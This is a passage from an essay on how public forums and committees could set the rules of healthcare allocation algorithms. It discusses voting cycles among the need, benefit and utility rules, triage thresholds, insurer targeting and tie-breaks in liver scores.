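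Amira and Chloe prefer need to benefit, Amira and Bruno prefer benefit to utility, and Bruno and Chloe prefer utility to need. Whichever rule the committee adopts, one of the others would beat it by two votes to one.

The chair could therefore decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the committee first votes between need and benefit, need wins but then loses to utility. If it starts with benefit and utility, need wins in the end, and if it starts with utility and need, benefit wins. The scoring model from the kidney survey would not solve this, because it would give all three rules the same score, as if the members had no preference, even though each pair produces a clear majority.

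Such cycles may be uncommon, and discussion may remove one if somebody changes their mind. But a committee can't assume there is always a "will of the public" for an algorithm to discover. It should publish its voting method before anyone knows which rule the method will favour, and publish its reasons after it makes the final choice.

### Triage, insurance and livers

A public forum could help a hospital set the threshold of its emergency triage tool in advance, though it can't help the nurse at the door. Citizens could discuss how many people should wait an extra 15 minutes so that the tool catches one more critical illness, and whether patients who need little time should have a fast track. A sign in the waiting room could explain the resulting rule. Because an appeal has to work within minutes, the most useful kind is a right to ask a nurse for a second look when symptoms get worse.

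For payers, a panel of health plan members could be a good way to choose the target. They could compare the three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues tested and decide whether extra nursing should go to the costliest patients, those whose crises are most avoidable, or the sickest. This would help people like Denise, for whom a right of appeal is no use. A panel could also consider what a few months without back pain are worth, provided its members don't share in the savings. The appeals condition covers more than mistakes in individual cases. If doctors can show that an injection helps a certain group of patients, they should be able to get the criteria changed for the whole group.

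Public weights would have to be used differently in the liver score. Ties are common in a kidney exchange because the algorithm counts whole transplants, but two liver patients will seldom have exactly the same predicted benefit in days. The NHS could treat scores within, say, 100 days of each other as equal and let publicly chosen priorities decide among those patients, since the predictions are probably no more precise than that. A forum could give some weight to severe symptoms or to time spent waiting.

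The larger dispute over how many years of life to count is too important to leave to a tie-break. The 2025 review consulted patients and charities on draft recommendations, whereas the Maryland researchers asked people about principles before anyone had written a framework. A forum on livers could follow the Maryland approach, starting with George and Leila and asking people how many years the score should count. It should then show them how many patients of each age would die waiting under their answer, and ask the question again.
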